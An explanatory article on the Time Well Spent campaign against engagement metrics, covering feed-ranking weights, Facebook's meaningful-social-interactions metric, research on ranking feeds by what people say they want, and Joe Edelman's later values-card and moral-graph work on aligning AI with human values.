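# Time Well Spent: the critique of engagement-maximizing technology

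## Engagement metrics and the proposal to replace them

Time Well Spent was a campaign against technology companies' use of engagement to measure success. Engagement is recorded use of a product, such as clicks, likes, comments, visits and minutes spent. Tristan Harris, James Williams and Joe Edelman began the campaign in the early 2010s. Harris and Williams worked at Google, and Edelman had worked at Couchsurfing, a website where travelers find free places to stay in strangers' homes. They argued that a company that builds an app to maximize engagement will not give people what they value. They wanted companies to measure time well spent, meaning time that people are glad of on reflection. In 2018, Facebook took up the phrase, and the campaign grew into the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that now also campaigns on AI.

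### How a number steers a product

Suppose the makers of a video app are deciding whether the next video should start by itself. They give autoplay to a random half of their users and leave the other half with the old version. After a week or two, they compare the halves on a number they chose in advance, such as minutes watched per user per day, and keep the version that scores higher. Because they assigned users at random, a gap too large to be luck must come from autoplay. Engineers call this an A/B test. A big company runs a great many of them, each starting from the last winner, so after a few years the chosen number has shaped the product more than any mission statement has. Some of the changes that raise minutes watched will do so by keeping people up until three in the morning, even if nobody on the team wants that.

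Minutes watched is a proxy metric, an easily measured number that stands in for a goal that is hard to measure. Its defenders usually appeal to revealed preference, the practice of inferring what people want from what they chose or did. They argue that people who kept watching must have wanted to.

Feeds use such numbers more directly. Thousands of posts compete for a few dozen places on a user's screen, and a recommender system, the software that selects and ranks them, has to put them in order. A model trained on past behavior estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions on this post, such as liking it, replying to it or reporting it. The software then multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results:

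$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is the weight on that action. X, formerly Twitter, describes the final score of a post in its For You feed in these terms, and in August 2026 it published the weights. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the code, counts about sixty predicted actions. A like had a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. Each predicted second of viewing added 0.004.

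In a hypothetical example, a user has a 10% chance of liking post A and a 1% chance of replying to it, so A scores 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10. For post B both chances are 4%, so B scores 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. If the user also has a 0.1% chance of reporting B, its score drops by 0.234 and it falls below A. The weight on reports looks very large because reports are rare. It multiplies the small predicted probability of a report, so the popular reading of the code that one actual report cancels 468 likes is wrong.

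The model learns the probabilities from data, but people choose the weights, so a company can change which posts its feed ranks highly without retraining it. In the weights that Twitter published earlier, which *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) reuses for a simulation, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. In August 2026 a reply counted ten times as much. By December the weight on a like had risen to 0.708, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that platforms adjust these weights often.

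Williams (2018), in *Stand Out of Our Light*, traces the habit of scoring products by clicks and minutes to advertising. Before the web, advertisers could hardly tell which of their ads worked. Then browsers began to store cookies, small files that let a site follow a user from page to page, and analytics software used this data to report clicks, ad views and time on site. Since site owners were already looking at these reports, they came to judge everything else on the site by the same measures. Services that sell ad space also had a financial reason to do so, because each further minute a user stays gives them more space to sell, whether or not the user is glad to have stayed. Harris (2017), in *An Arms Race for Your Attention*, therefore advises judging a company's real goals by what it is beholden to and ignoring its mission statement.

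Search advertising is a partial exception. Someone who searches for "plumber" wants to find one, and the search company can make money by quickly sending that person to an advertiser. Harris first made his case to Google, so he relied on this point.

### Where the campaign came from

Harris joined Google in 2011, when it bought his startup, and worked on email. His team discussed whether a list should bounce or slide, but he recalls in Stanford eCorner's *Questioning What You Do* (2024) that nobody asked when email makes a net-positive difference to someone's life. After a year he was burnt out and close to leaving. In February 2013 he sent a few coworkers a slide deck, *A Call to Minimize Distraction and Respect Users' Attention* (Harris, 2013). He wrote that a handful of designers at Google, Apple and Facebook were shaping how millions of people spend their attention, and that they "should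 feel an enormous responsibility to get this right." Tens of thousands of employees eventually looked at the deck, and Harris stayed on for about three years as a design ethicist.

Williams worked at Google for more than ten years and won its highest internal award for his work on advertising products, according to *The question*, a page from CRASSH, the Cambridge research center that helped run the prize that led to his book. He left to study the ethics of attention at Oxford. He told Sifted he had been unsettled that success for nearly every platform meant more time, more scrolling and more ads shown, none of which were anyone's own goals.

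In his lecture *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, Edelman says he was at Couchsurfing in 2008, where the staff tried to maximize the meaningful time that members spent with each other. By 2012 he was alarmed by the hours people were spending on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube. Harris presented Edelman's kind of measure to a wider public at a TEDx conference in Brussels in 2014, and left Google around the end of 2015 to campaign full time.

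Accounts differ on who coined the phrase. Salon's *A social conscience for the tech industry* (2017) and RadicalxChange's biography *Joe Edelman* both credit Edelman with the concept, and the biography ties the phrase to a family of metrics. In a January 2018 article from The Verge, reposted by techyes, Edelman says that he and Harris coined the term five years earlier, or about 2013. Harris's biography in the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *How do you ethically steer the thoughts and actions* credits Harris alone. Accounts also differ on when the campaign began. Quartz's *Technology’s “Time Well Spent” movement has lost its meaning* dates it to 2013, with the slides. The Center for Humane Technology's *Impact and Story* also says the slides launched the movement, and does not mention Edelman or Williams. Seattle Pacific University's *James Williams ’05* says Williams co-founded it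 in 2014.

Most of these are biographical notes that the person or an employer had reason to shape, so they are weak evidence. The two texts by Harris are better evidence, but on a narrower point. The 2013 slides contain neither the phrase nor a new metric. They propose design remedies: bundling notifications into digests, putting a little friction in front of temptations, and setting up a design ethics team. The 2014 talk includes both the phrase and Couchsurfing's metric. Whoever coined the phrase, the diagnosis seems to be mainly Harris's, and the metric came from Couchsurfing, where Edelman had worked.

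### The argument from the slot machine

Harris begins the talk, which is transcribed on Amara, by describing how he pulls down on his phone to refresh his email, then does it again a minute later. He compares this to playing a slot machine. People are more likely to keep repeating an action when its reward is unpredictable than when it comes every time, and mail, notifications and feeds all offer unpredictable rewards. Some designers reinforce the effect on purpose. Harris told PBS that Twitter's short delay before showing the number of new notifications lets anticipation build, and Williams points to Nir Eyal's design manual *Hooked*, in which a variable reward is the third of four stages in forming a habit.

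The comparison explains repeated checking well enough, but it does not show how much of the checking is compulsive. Letters also arrived unpredictably, and people had good reasons to check the mailbox. Separating the effect of unpredictable timing from the value of the messages would require an experiment that varies the timing and keeps the messages the same, and Harris does not cite one.

Harris next argues that understanding the trick does not stop it from working. He is a designer and knows the psychology, but when he gets an email about being tagged in a photo, he clicks even though he knows he will lose twenty minutes. Switching everything off doesn't solve the problem, because then he worries about missing something important. This step matters most to the case against engagement. If people do things that they can foresee regretting, a click is poor evidence of what they want, and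 revealed preference fails just where the companies rely on it. In the slides, Harris raises the objection that users make their own choices and answers "Not always." His evidence is mostly his own experience and the laughter of people who recognize it. The research he does cite, by Gloria Mark, measures how interruptions affect people (they take about 23 minutes to get back to a task), not whether people can resist them.

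If knowing about these weaknesses does not help users, designers have to act, and in the slides Harris explains why companies will not do so individually. Successful products compete by exploiting the weaknesses, so a company that stops loses ground to one that continues. Harris calls this an arms race and a tragedy of the commons. He thought small startups could not end it but Google could, because it set the notification rules on more than half of the world's mobile phones and its main business was answering searches.

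In the talk, he says designers should change the goal and then the measure. His example is a chat program. Its designers normally try to make sending a message easy, so John's passing thought breaks Nancy's concentration. If they aimed instead for the best possible communication between two people, Nancy could mark herself as busy for thirty minutes and the program would hold John's message until she was done, unless he marked it as urgent. But designers will abandon such a goal if their A/B tests measure messages sent, so it needs its own metric.

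### The Couchsurfing metric

Harris's model for such a number is a measure he says Couchsurfing introduced in 2007. After a guest and a host met, the company estimated the hours they had spent together from the number of days, and asked both how positive the experience had been. It then subtracted the time people had spent on the website from the positive hours, "because that's a cost to people's lives." The company called the result "net orchestrated conviviality."

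An example with invented figures shows how far this departs from engagement. A guest and a host spend a combined 4 hours on the site, then 20 hours together that both enjoy. That makes 40 good hours, counting each person's hours separately. The company then tests a worse search page, and the same pair need 8 hours on the site to find each other.

| | Old search page | Worse search page |
|---|---|---|
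| Good hours together (2 people × 20) | 40 | 40 |
| Hours on the site | 4 | 8 |
| Score if the measure is time spent | 4 | 8 |
| Score if the measure is net good hours | 36 | 32 |

The worse page doubles time spent, so it wins an A/B test on that metric and the company adopts it, but it loses a test on net good hours. The penalty is mild because the hours people spend together far exceed the hours they spend on the site. Halving the original 4 hours on the site would raise the score by 2 points, while extending the time people spend together by a tenth would raise it by 4. The subtraction also treats an hour of searching as canceling an hour of good company, and Harris gives no reason for weighting the two equally.

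He describes the result as hours that "would have never existed" without Couchsurfing. The formula does not establish that, because it has no term for what the two people would have done otherwise. Suppose the guest would have had 10 good hours with other travelers in a hostel, and the host 6 with friends at home. Then the site's real contribution is 40 − 16 − 4, or 20 hours, a little over half of the score. The omission matters little when choosing between two search pages, because people in both halves of the test have much the same alternatives and the baseline roughly cancels. But the formula cannot support the larger claim that a company adds good hours to people's lives unless someone also measures a comparison group, such as travelers who looked for a host and by chance did not find one.

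The metric also depends on what people report. This is partly a strength, since a rating given after the visit is closer to reflection than a click is. But guests who stayed for free have reason to be kind, and people who had a bad time may not answer. The hours are also estimated from a count of days. Couchsurfing was at least in a good position to ask its members about their visits. Stanford's *Update on Current Research Findings on CouchSurfing*, which covers research done when the site had close to 3 million members, reports that Couchsurfing collected detailed information about members' dealings with one another.

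Couchsurfing also didn't need members to spend time on its site to make money. The Magazine reports that it relied on optional contributions, which members made when they verified an address and which came to nearly $2 million in 2010. It lost no revenue when members found a host in ten minutes and logged off. A company that sells ads, however, makes its money from the time that Couchsurfing subtracted. Harris saw this difficulty, and in the talk he asks for a label like the organic one on food, with better placement in app stores for products that earn it. Williams endorses the Couchsurfing measure in his book but doubts that better measurement will be enough unless users also get a real say in design.

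Harris also imagines a professional network that counts job offers people were excited to get, and a dating service that counts fulfilling relationships. In both, as at Couchsurfing, the benefit comes away from the screen, so screen time clearly counts against the service. On a video feed, the benefit comes from the screen time itself. Someone who watches for an hour and is glad of 40 minutes of it has gained something, yet the Couchsurfing rule would score that hour as minus one hour, and a video service would score highest if nobody watched. Harris's imagined social network for cooks is closer to what a feed needs, because it adds the articles people were glad they read and subtracts the ones they weren't. But while a host and a guest can answer a question about one visit, nobody will answer one about each of the two hundred clips they watched in an evening. The company would have to survey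 a small sample, train a model to predict the remaining answers, add the prediction to the ranking formula as one more probability, and choose how much weight to give it.

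## What happened when feeds were ranked for more than engagement

On January 11, 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced a change to the News Feed that he said would help ensure "that Facebook is time well spent." Newton (2018), in *'Time well spent' is shaping up to be tech's next big debate*, wrote that the company had co-opted the campaign. That same month, Harris called Facebook "a living, breathing crime scene" on NBC.

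Mosseri, who ran Facebook's News Feed, explained the change in *Bringing People Closer Together* (2018). News Feed already ranked posts partly by how many people reacted, commented or shared. Facebook would now also predict which posts would start conversations between friends, and rank those higher. It would show more from friends and family and less from publishers and businesses. Posts that would rise included a friend asking for advice and a news article that set off a lot of discussion.

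Zuckerberg expected the January change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Three weeks later, Facebook (2018) announced that it had cut time on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day. Zuckerberg put the cut at about 5% in Facebook's *META Q4 2017 Earnings Call*, which works out at two minutes out of 43 for each of 1.4 billion daily users. But the cut came from updates in the last quarter of 2017, such as showing fewer viral videos, so it does not measure the effect of the January change.

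The company also had a less public motive, which was to revive engagement. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article drawing on internal documents, reported that comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017. People had been writing fewer original posts for years, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. According to the broadcaster KEYT, the company quickly drew up a plan that December for a new metric called meaningful social interactions. It was meant both to serve as a proxy for well-being and to increase engagement.

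### How well-being became a count of comments

Zuckerberg cited research in which people who used social media to connect with others tended to be happier and healthier. He said passive watching may not have the same effects. If so, a feed that gets friends talking is better than one that keeps them watching. But software cannot detect whether a conversation meant anything to the people in it, so Facebook counted actions it could record and assigned points to each.

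Alpert (2018), in *Metrics by proxy*, sketches how a team gets from the first idea to the second. Alpert worked at Facebook, though not on this project, so the numbers are only illustrative. Suppose surveys find that people value a comment about twice as much as a like, and value both more when they come from friends. The team then writes down something like

$$3 \times (2 \times \text{friend comments} + \text{friend likes}) + (2 \times \text{other comments} + \text{other likes})$$

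Alpert calls the result silly-looking but defends it as the best available attempt to turn what people told researchers into a number. The points in the leaked documents were much steeper:

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Facebook then multiplied these points by a factor that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The fivefold weight on emoji reactions, which applied equally to angry faces and hearts, was older than the metric. The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* dates it to 2017. Nieman Lab (2021) explains that Facebook took a reaction as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression.

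A post with more comments is not necessarily better for anyone, even if a survey shows that the average comment means more to people than the average like. People comment a great deal when they are arguing, so a feed that favors posts with many comments will often favor arguments. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this in the fall of 2018. A BuzzFeed post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking the post or fighting about race. If every comment counted as significant and every share came without text, the post would have scored 480,000 points for comments and 65,000 for shares before multipliers, as much as a post with 545,000 likes and no comments or shares.

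Couchsurfing had asked the guest and the host how their visit went. Facebook's point system included no such question about individual exchanges, and nothing in the leaked list subtracted points for a bad one. But Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin report in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* that the company later planned to stop counting bullying and spammy comments.

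### What Facebook's researchers found

Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, and many said their feeds had got worse. One memo reported that people found posts from close connections more meaningful and more trustworthy than posts from distant acquaintances. But Hagey and Horwitz report that the effect of weighting comments and reshares outweighed this benefit. Researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares." In April 2019 two of them wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from half to 80%. They heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

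The parties' accounts are weaker evidence than they seem, because a party that has turned nasty has a motive to blame an algorithm. Peretti also stood to lose traffic. Facebook's tests of one component, "downstream MSI," are better evidence. This component ranked a post higher if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to share it or comment on it. Reducing it for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020.

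Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, then proposed extending the fix to other topics. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." The company had introduced MSI two years earlier as a stand-in for people's well-being, but now a fall in MSI was a reason to reject a change that staff thought would be good for people. Facebook eventually cut the weight of the angry reaction to zero, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*, a summary of The Washington Post's reporting.

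Facebook disputed the Journal's account. A spokesman, Andy Stone, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, which research traced back many decades. That is surely right, but the claim in the internal memos was narrower, that the change rewarded divisive posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will exploit any optimization and that Facebook had a team to track this down. Clegg (2021), in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accused the Journal of cherry-picking quotations and said that turning down a researcher's idea is not the same as ignoring research. He did not address the point weights. In August 2021 Facebook began putting less weight on how likely people were to comment on or share political posts, and Backstrom conceded that the downsides of engagement metrics for such topics outweighed the benefits.

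### Surveys, and Edelman's part in them

Facebook also moved closer to the campaign's idea in 2019, when it began asking users whether a post was "worth your time." *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explains that the company combined patterns in the answers with facts about each post, such as its author, type and engagement, to predict which links a given user would find worthwhile. It then ranked those links higher. Engagement was still an input, but it served as evidence of how a person would answer. Facebook extended the method to photos and videos that August. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced further questions, about inspiring posts and unwanted topics, and said engagement would remain one signal among many.

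According to Edelman's biography on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, his survey-based "Time Well Spent" metrics "led directly to changes" in the ranking of Facebook's News Feed and Apple's App Store. Some circumstances fit the claim about Facebook. Zuckerberg used the phrase, Alpert describes it as a goal a Facebook team might set itself, and "worth your time" is similar wording. But Facebook's announcements credit its own surveys and do not mention Edelman. Facebook was also surveying users well before it adopted the phrase. Its *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (2015) describes asking tens of thousands of people a day, in part to find viral hoaxes that got many comments but that people didn't want to see.

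Edelman's own writing at the time is also hard to reconcile with the claim. In January 2018 he published two essays advising Facebook on how to design for users' values, which he said would require "profound changes to how software gets made." Facebook had not made those changes. For Apple, the biography seems to be the only support. The campaign plainly influenced Facebook's vocabulary and may well have influenced its surveys, but the phrase "led directly" rests on Edelman's word.

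### Recommender alignment

Meanwhile, researchers began to treat feeds as a case of the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what matters to the people it serves or affects. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) calls this case recommender alignment and describes the three-step process companies were already using to work on it.

The response to clickbait is a simple example of ranking for more than engagement. Early recommender systems ranked items by how likely people were to click, so misleading headlines did well. Designers first noticed the problem, then named and defined it. Next, they had people label examples as clickbait or not, and trained a model to recognize more. Finally, they adjusted the ranking, which they could do by adding the model's output to the training objective, moving individual items down as the feed loaded, or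 tracking the amount of clickbait in A/B tests and favoring product changes that reduced it.

Stray and colleagues include meaningful social interactions, a proxy for well-being, among their cases and note that Facebook had published nothing about the outcomes. In their terms, Facebook's trouble came at the second step. Companies had human judgments of what was clickbait, but Facebook's points for meaningful interaction counted the same kinds of behavior it already counted. The "worth your time" surveys are closer to proper labels.

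Stray and colleagues mainly criticize the three steps for being reactive. Companies deal with problems one at a time, often after they have spread, and a fix can cause a new problem that is harder to measure. Optimizing for minutes spent instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The problems that get attention are also the ones that designers and their friends happen to notice. Stray and colleagues want users to take part in design and directly control how a system applies their values.

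They also want systems to rely on informed judgments that people make afterward, and they count "time well spent" as one of these. Many people say they watch more television than they approve of in retrospect. A company could show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and ask them to reflect on it and rate it. This would avoid asking about two hundred clips in an evening, but one rating for a whole month gives a model little information about any single clip.

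### Inferring value from behavior

Someone still has to decide how much a reply should count relative to a like. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, try to learn this from data. They treat value as a hidden variable $V$, equal to 1 if the user values a tweet and 0 if not. They call a click on Twitter's "See less often" option the anchor, $A$, and assume that a user who clicks it does not value that tweet.

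A simplified example with invented figures shows how the anchor fixes the meaning of everything else. Suppose users click "See less often" on 1% of all tweets, and the researchers assume that half of all tweets are unwanted. Users must then be clicking it on 2% of the unwanted ones. If every unwanted tweet has the same chance of getting this click, then for any other behavior $b$,

$$P(V=0 \mid b) = \frac{P(A=1 \mid b)}{P(A=1 \mid V=0)}$$

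Suppose users click "See less often" on 2% of the tweets they don't want, 0.8% of the tweets they replied to and 0.2% of the tweets they retweeted. If they click it only on unwanted tweets, then 40% (0.8/2) of the replied-to tweets were unwanted, compared with 10% of the retweeted ones. A retweet is therefore better evidence of value than a reply, and no one had to pick the weights by hand. The 2% figure depends on an arbitrary assumption that half of all tweets are unwanted, but changing that assumption only rescales the scores.

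The full model allows some behaviors to directly affect the chance of the anchor click. It also represents how behaviors depend on each other, since a user may have to open a tweet before replying to it. To estimate these links, Milli and colleagues compare randomly chosen recommendations with ones chosen by an algorithm, and assume that the second group contains more valuable items. They warn that this is rough. If the algorithm was built to get clicks, people will click more on its choices for reasons unrelated to value.

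In the model, which was applied to data from millions of Twitter users, a retweet counted as stronger evidence than a reply, and a reply as stronger evidence than a click. The model also used combinations of behaviors to make inferences that a weighted sum cannot. The researchers assessed its validity qualitatively rather than by whether engagement rose, because they had set out to measure something other than engagement.

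The approach improves on choosing 1, 5 and 30, but its results depend heavily on the anchor, "See less often", which people click when a tweet annoys them on the spot. When Harris opens a photo and loses twenty minutes, he has no reason to click it on the photo. A model with this anchor would probably score many things as valued that people later regret, so it is better at finding unwanted posts than time well spent.

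### Experiments on what people say they want

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) directly tested Twitter's feed with 806 American users recruited in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all of these tweets in random order.

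The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much the chronological tweets varied). They were also 0.24 standard deviations higher on both partisanship and hostility to the reader's political opponents. Reading them made people feel worse about those opponents, by 0.17 standard deviations. These effects are small to moderate. People's choice of accounts cannot explain them, since the chronological tweets came from accounts that people had chosen to follow. People also did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm picked. Yet Twitter's own randomized experiments, which the researchers cite, had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm, so people's stated preferences conflicted with those revealed by their behavior.

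Milli and colleagues also built each person a third feed from the tweets that person most wanted to see. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more posts that agreed with the reader's politics. They built the feed from tweets they had already collected, so the result does not show how people would behave if they used such a feed for months.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged news feeds for themselves. Their feeds resembled an engagement-maximizing feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. If engagement were just a noisy measure of what they wanted, their feeds should have resembled the engagement-maximizing feed somewhat more than random ones did. The curated feeds also had a similar level of posts from across the political divide, which eases the worry that people would choose posts they agree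 with politically.

The way researchers ask people what they want also makes a difference. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), some participants got a feed built from an interview about what they wanted, and 48% preferred it to the baseline feed, while 29% preferred the baseline. Among participants who specified their wishes through a structured manual process, 33% preferred their feed and 28% the baseline, a difference that chance could easily produce. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses a questionnaire about people's broader values to set the ranking weights. In one experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds and were asked to pick the one ranked by a particular value. This tested whether people can recognize the ranking, which matters if they are to control it, but not whether it serves them better.

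The largest field trial is *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), with 9,386 participants over six months around the 2024 US election. Its browser extension reordered, removed and added posts on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five alternative rankings or to the platform's own. According to the paper's full title, the result was reduced polarization "without sacrificing engagement." Because expert judges selected the alternative rankings for their potential social benefit, the trial is better evidence that a feed can be ranked for another goal without losing users than that such a feed gives people what they want.

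### What it costs a company

Facebook's daily users in the United States and Canada fell by 700,000 in the last quarter of 2017, partly because of the changes that cut viral video, but its revenue was 47% higher than a year earlier. Zuckerberg argued that people put up with ads to see something they care about, but skip them around a viral clip. Facebook showed only 4% more ads and charged 43% more for each, which is consistent with his argument but does not prove it, because nobody outside the company knows what it would have earned without the changes.

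Tests of meaningful social interactions in August 2018 showed that time spent had fallen while the number of daily users had mostly improved. But Facebook had tuned that feed for comments, so the results are little evidence of how people would respond to a feed tuned to survey answers.

Newer results on surveys are more favorable. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on survey answers about users' interests raised engagement, retention and satisfaction on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. According to Social Media Today, recommendations matched people's true interests, by Meta's measure, 48.3% of the time before the surveys and more than 70% afterward. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) reports that engagement and retention rose and low-quality content fell when a social media platform added a survey measure to the last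 stage of its ranking. A later version of the paper says that the experiment lasted 14 days and that the measure predicts whether people return the next day.

These results show that a company can rank feeds using survey answers without hurting its business. They probably overstate how often this is true, because companies have little reason to launch or publicize a change that loses users. Zuckerberg's answer to Stepanov suggests how Facebook treated such changes. A company that chooses survey questions because they predict return visits will also tend to discard the questions that matter most to the campaign, which are those that identify people who will return but wish they wouldn't.

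A longer trial with Meta's cooperation could provide more evidence. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes one in which university researchers and Meta employees change how volunteers' Facebook feeds are ranked, so that the ranking responds to the volunteers' feedback over several months. Because participants have to opt in, they may be more willing than most users to give feedback and less happy with their current feeds.

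## Edelman's path from better metrics to human values in AI

In 2016, two years before Facebook took up the campaign's phrase, Edelman gave a talk called "Is Anything Worth Maximizing?" A discussion of the talk on the forum Tildes quotes his example of software choosing between two desserts. A simple maximizer compares only a number for each dessert and picks the higher one, while a reason-based maximizer also uses the information that one dessert suits a person who wants to live intensely and the other a person who cares about elegance. According to one commenter, Edelman wanted platforms to be more like his hairstylist, who cares about giving him the haircut he wants.

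Another commenter, archevel, objected that the two maximizers differ only in which number they maximize. This is formally right, since anyone who consistently picks one dessert over another can be described as maximizing a number if we assign 2 to the dessert they pick and 1 to the other. But suppose Ana and Ben both order the chocolate cake, Ana because it is rich and Ben because it is the only dessert big enough to share. Software that uses only their orders will give both of them the same scores. If the restaurant adds a tiny, even richer truffle, the software will recommend it to both, which is wrong for Ben because he wants a dessert he can share. A reason-based maximizer may still compare numbers, but it calculates them from information that orders and clicks do not contain.

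Edelman later said on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 325*) that for about a decade he had been obsessed with what a recommender would need to know about people to recommend things that are good for them.

### The bar that counts smiles

In his later lecture, *Practical Techniques to Align Markets, Recommenders, Social Networks, and Organizations*, Edelman calls the campaign's original plan naive because he had assumed the problem was technological. He now thinks it has deeper causes in markets, voting and schools. These institutions help people reach goals, things they would speed up or delegate if they could, such as buying toothpaste, but are worse at providing what people would rather linger over, such as an evening with friends. People can describe their goals in detail but only vaguely what they find meaningful, so a company that asks customers what they need mostly hears about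 goals. Edelman supports this account with examples, such as families moving from the porch to separate screens, rather than data.

The vagueness also makes meaning hard to measure. Suppose the owner of several bars wants them to be good places to relax and connect with friends. Beer sales are a poor measure, because people absorbed in conversation may drink less. The number of visitors may depend mostly on location and marketing. The owner could install cameras and count smiles per hour, but then a manager can raise the score by hiring a comedian, whether or not anyone connects with a friend. If the bars compete on smiles, one might put a drug in the air and another might offer half-price drinks to people who bring smiling friends.

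Edelman concludes that any measure of behavior can be manipulated, because people can be pressured or steered into the behavior. Measures of feelings or desires have the same problem. If a bar spreads the idea that a good person is cheerful and open, its customers may try to feel that way, or believe that they do. The original campaign has this problem too, since Couchsurfing's measure relied on how positive people said their time together had been. A community that expects every visit to be wonderful can raise that number without making any visit better.

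### Attentional policies and values cards

Edelman looked for something harder to manipulate, and settled on what people pay attention to when they choose. He drew on the economist Amartya Sen and the philosophers Ruth Chang, David Velleman and Charles Taylor. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines an attentional policy as a criterion that a person pays attention to when making a choice. A policy is constitutive if the person considers attending to it part of living well, and not just a means to something else. A value is a set of constitutive attentional policies that people often use together in the same kind of choice.

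Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Both checks are attentional policies, but only the second is part of a value, because being open matters only as a means to having dinner. A values card records one value, with a title, a short summary and a list of its constitutive attentional policies.

The lecture uses two kinds of creativity to show why a single word does not specify what a person values. Bilal loves trading quick ideas with a partner. He attends to the rhythm of the conversation, how the other person reacts, and who would make a good companion, so he needs low stakes and a choice of partners. Florencia attends to her longest-lasting curiosities, ways of studying them, and places where she can pursue them deeply. She needs quiet and colleagues who know her work. A company that asked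 both whether its app "supports creativity" could not tell which of them it was serving.

Edelman uses a card as a measure by asking whether people in a place can attend to what is on it and make choices based on it. He also checks that the value connects to meaningful experiences in the person's past. If they hold it for a single specific reason, such as pleasing a group, he considers it a goal instead. In his redesign of Apple's App Store, a phone that had recommended an app for intellectual community would later ask whether the user was finding companions and questions they were curious about. Apple could rank apps by the answers, and users could compare Apple's recommendations with Facebook's.

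These questions are more specific than "was this worth your time?", and entertaining people with a comedian would not improve their answers. But the answers are still self-reported, so people can misremember what they attended to or learn which answers a company wants. Edelman claims only that the measure is much harder to manipulate. He also says he has no plan for getting the large platforms to adopt it.

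### From cards to a moral graph

Large language models offered a way to interview many people about their values, and Edelman's work moved toward AI. His group took the name Institute for Meaning Alignment in August 2023 and is now a nonprofit called the Meaning Alignment Institute. OpenAI gave it a grant to design a democratic process for deciding how a model should behave. Edelman opens his introduction to the project on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI safety, by asking readers to imagine being Instagram's recommender and suddenly being able to wonder whether people regret the videos they paused to watch.

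The process, Moral Graph Elicitation, starts with a question a user might ask a chatbot. A participant says what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and GPT-4 interviews them about it. If someone offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 may ask what good thing the rule protects, when they lived by it, or what a person they admire would pay attention to. GPT-4 then writes a values card, which the participant can edit.

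The next step is to relate the cards to one another. In the talk *What are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, Klingefjord explains why the group does not average people's values. People in the city and people with big families in the countryside need different values, and an average would also discard what some people have learned from experience. Participants instead judge which of two values is wiser in a given context. Value A is wiser than value B for a person if, once they have learned to choose by A, they no longer need B in that context. A may clarify what was important about B, or balance that against something else that matters. For example, a person who tries to be honest with everyone may find that this sometimes hurts people needlessly, and come to value a mix of honesty and tact.

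Since such judgments are hard to make in the abstract, GPT-4 writes a short story in which someone moves from one value to the other. Participants say whether the person became wiser. If a majority agrees, the researchers add a link from the less wise value to the wiser one, building up a moral graph.

To find the wisest values in each context, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, a method that Google developed to rank web pages. Up to an overall scale, and with PageRank's usual setting, the score of a value $v$ is

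$$r(v) = 1 + 0.85 \sum_{u \to v} \frac{r(u)}{n_u}$$

The sum covers every value $u$ with a link to $v$, and $n_u$ is the number of links from $u$. Suppose participants judge A wiser than three other values, and D wiser than A. With no other links, each of the three scores 1, so A scores 1 + 3 × 0.85 = 3.55, and D scores 1 + 0.85 × 3.55 ≈ 4.02. D ranks above A, although only one link leads to it and three lead to A. A rare but well-regarded value can therefore rank first. The ranking also relies on the assumption that D is wiser than the three values that nobody compared it with.

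### The trial with 500 Americans

The researchers tried the process on 500 people who were representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions: a Christian girl asks what to do about a possible abortion, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asks what weapons the rioters of January 6, 2021 carried. The process took a median of 15 minutes, and 97% of participants arrived at a card. The final graph had 85 values and 100 links.

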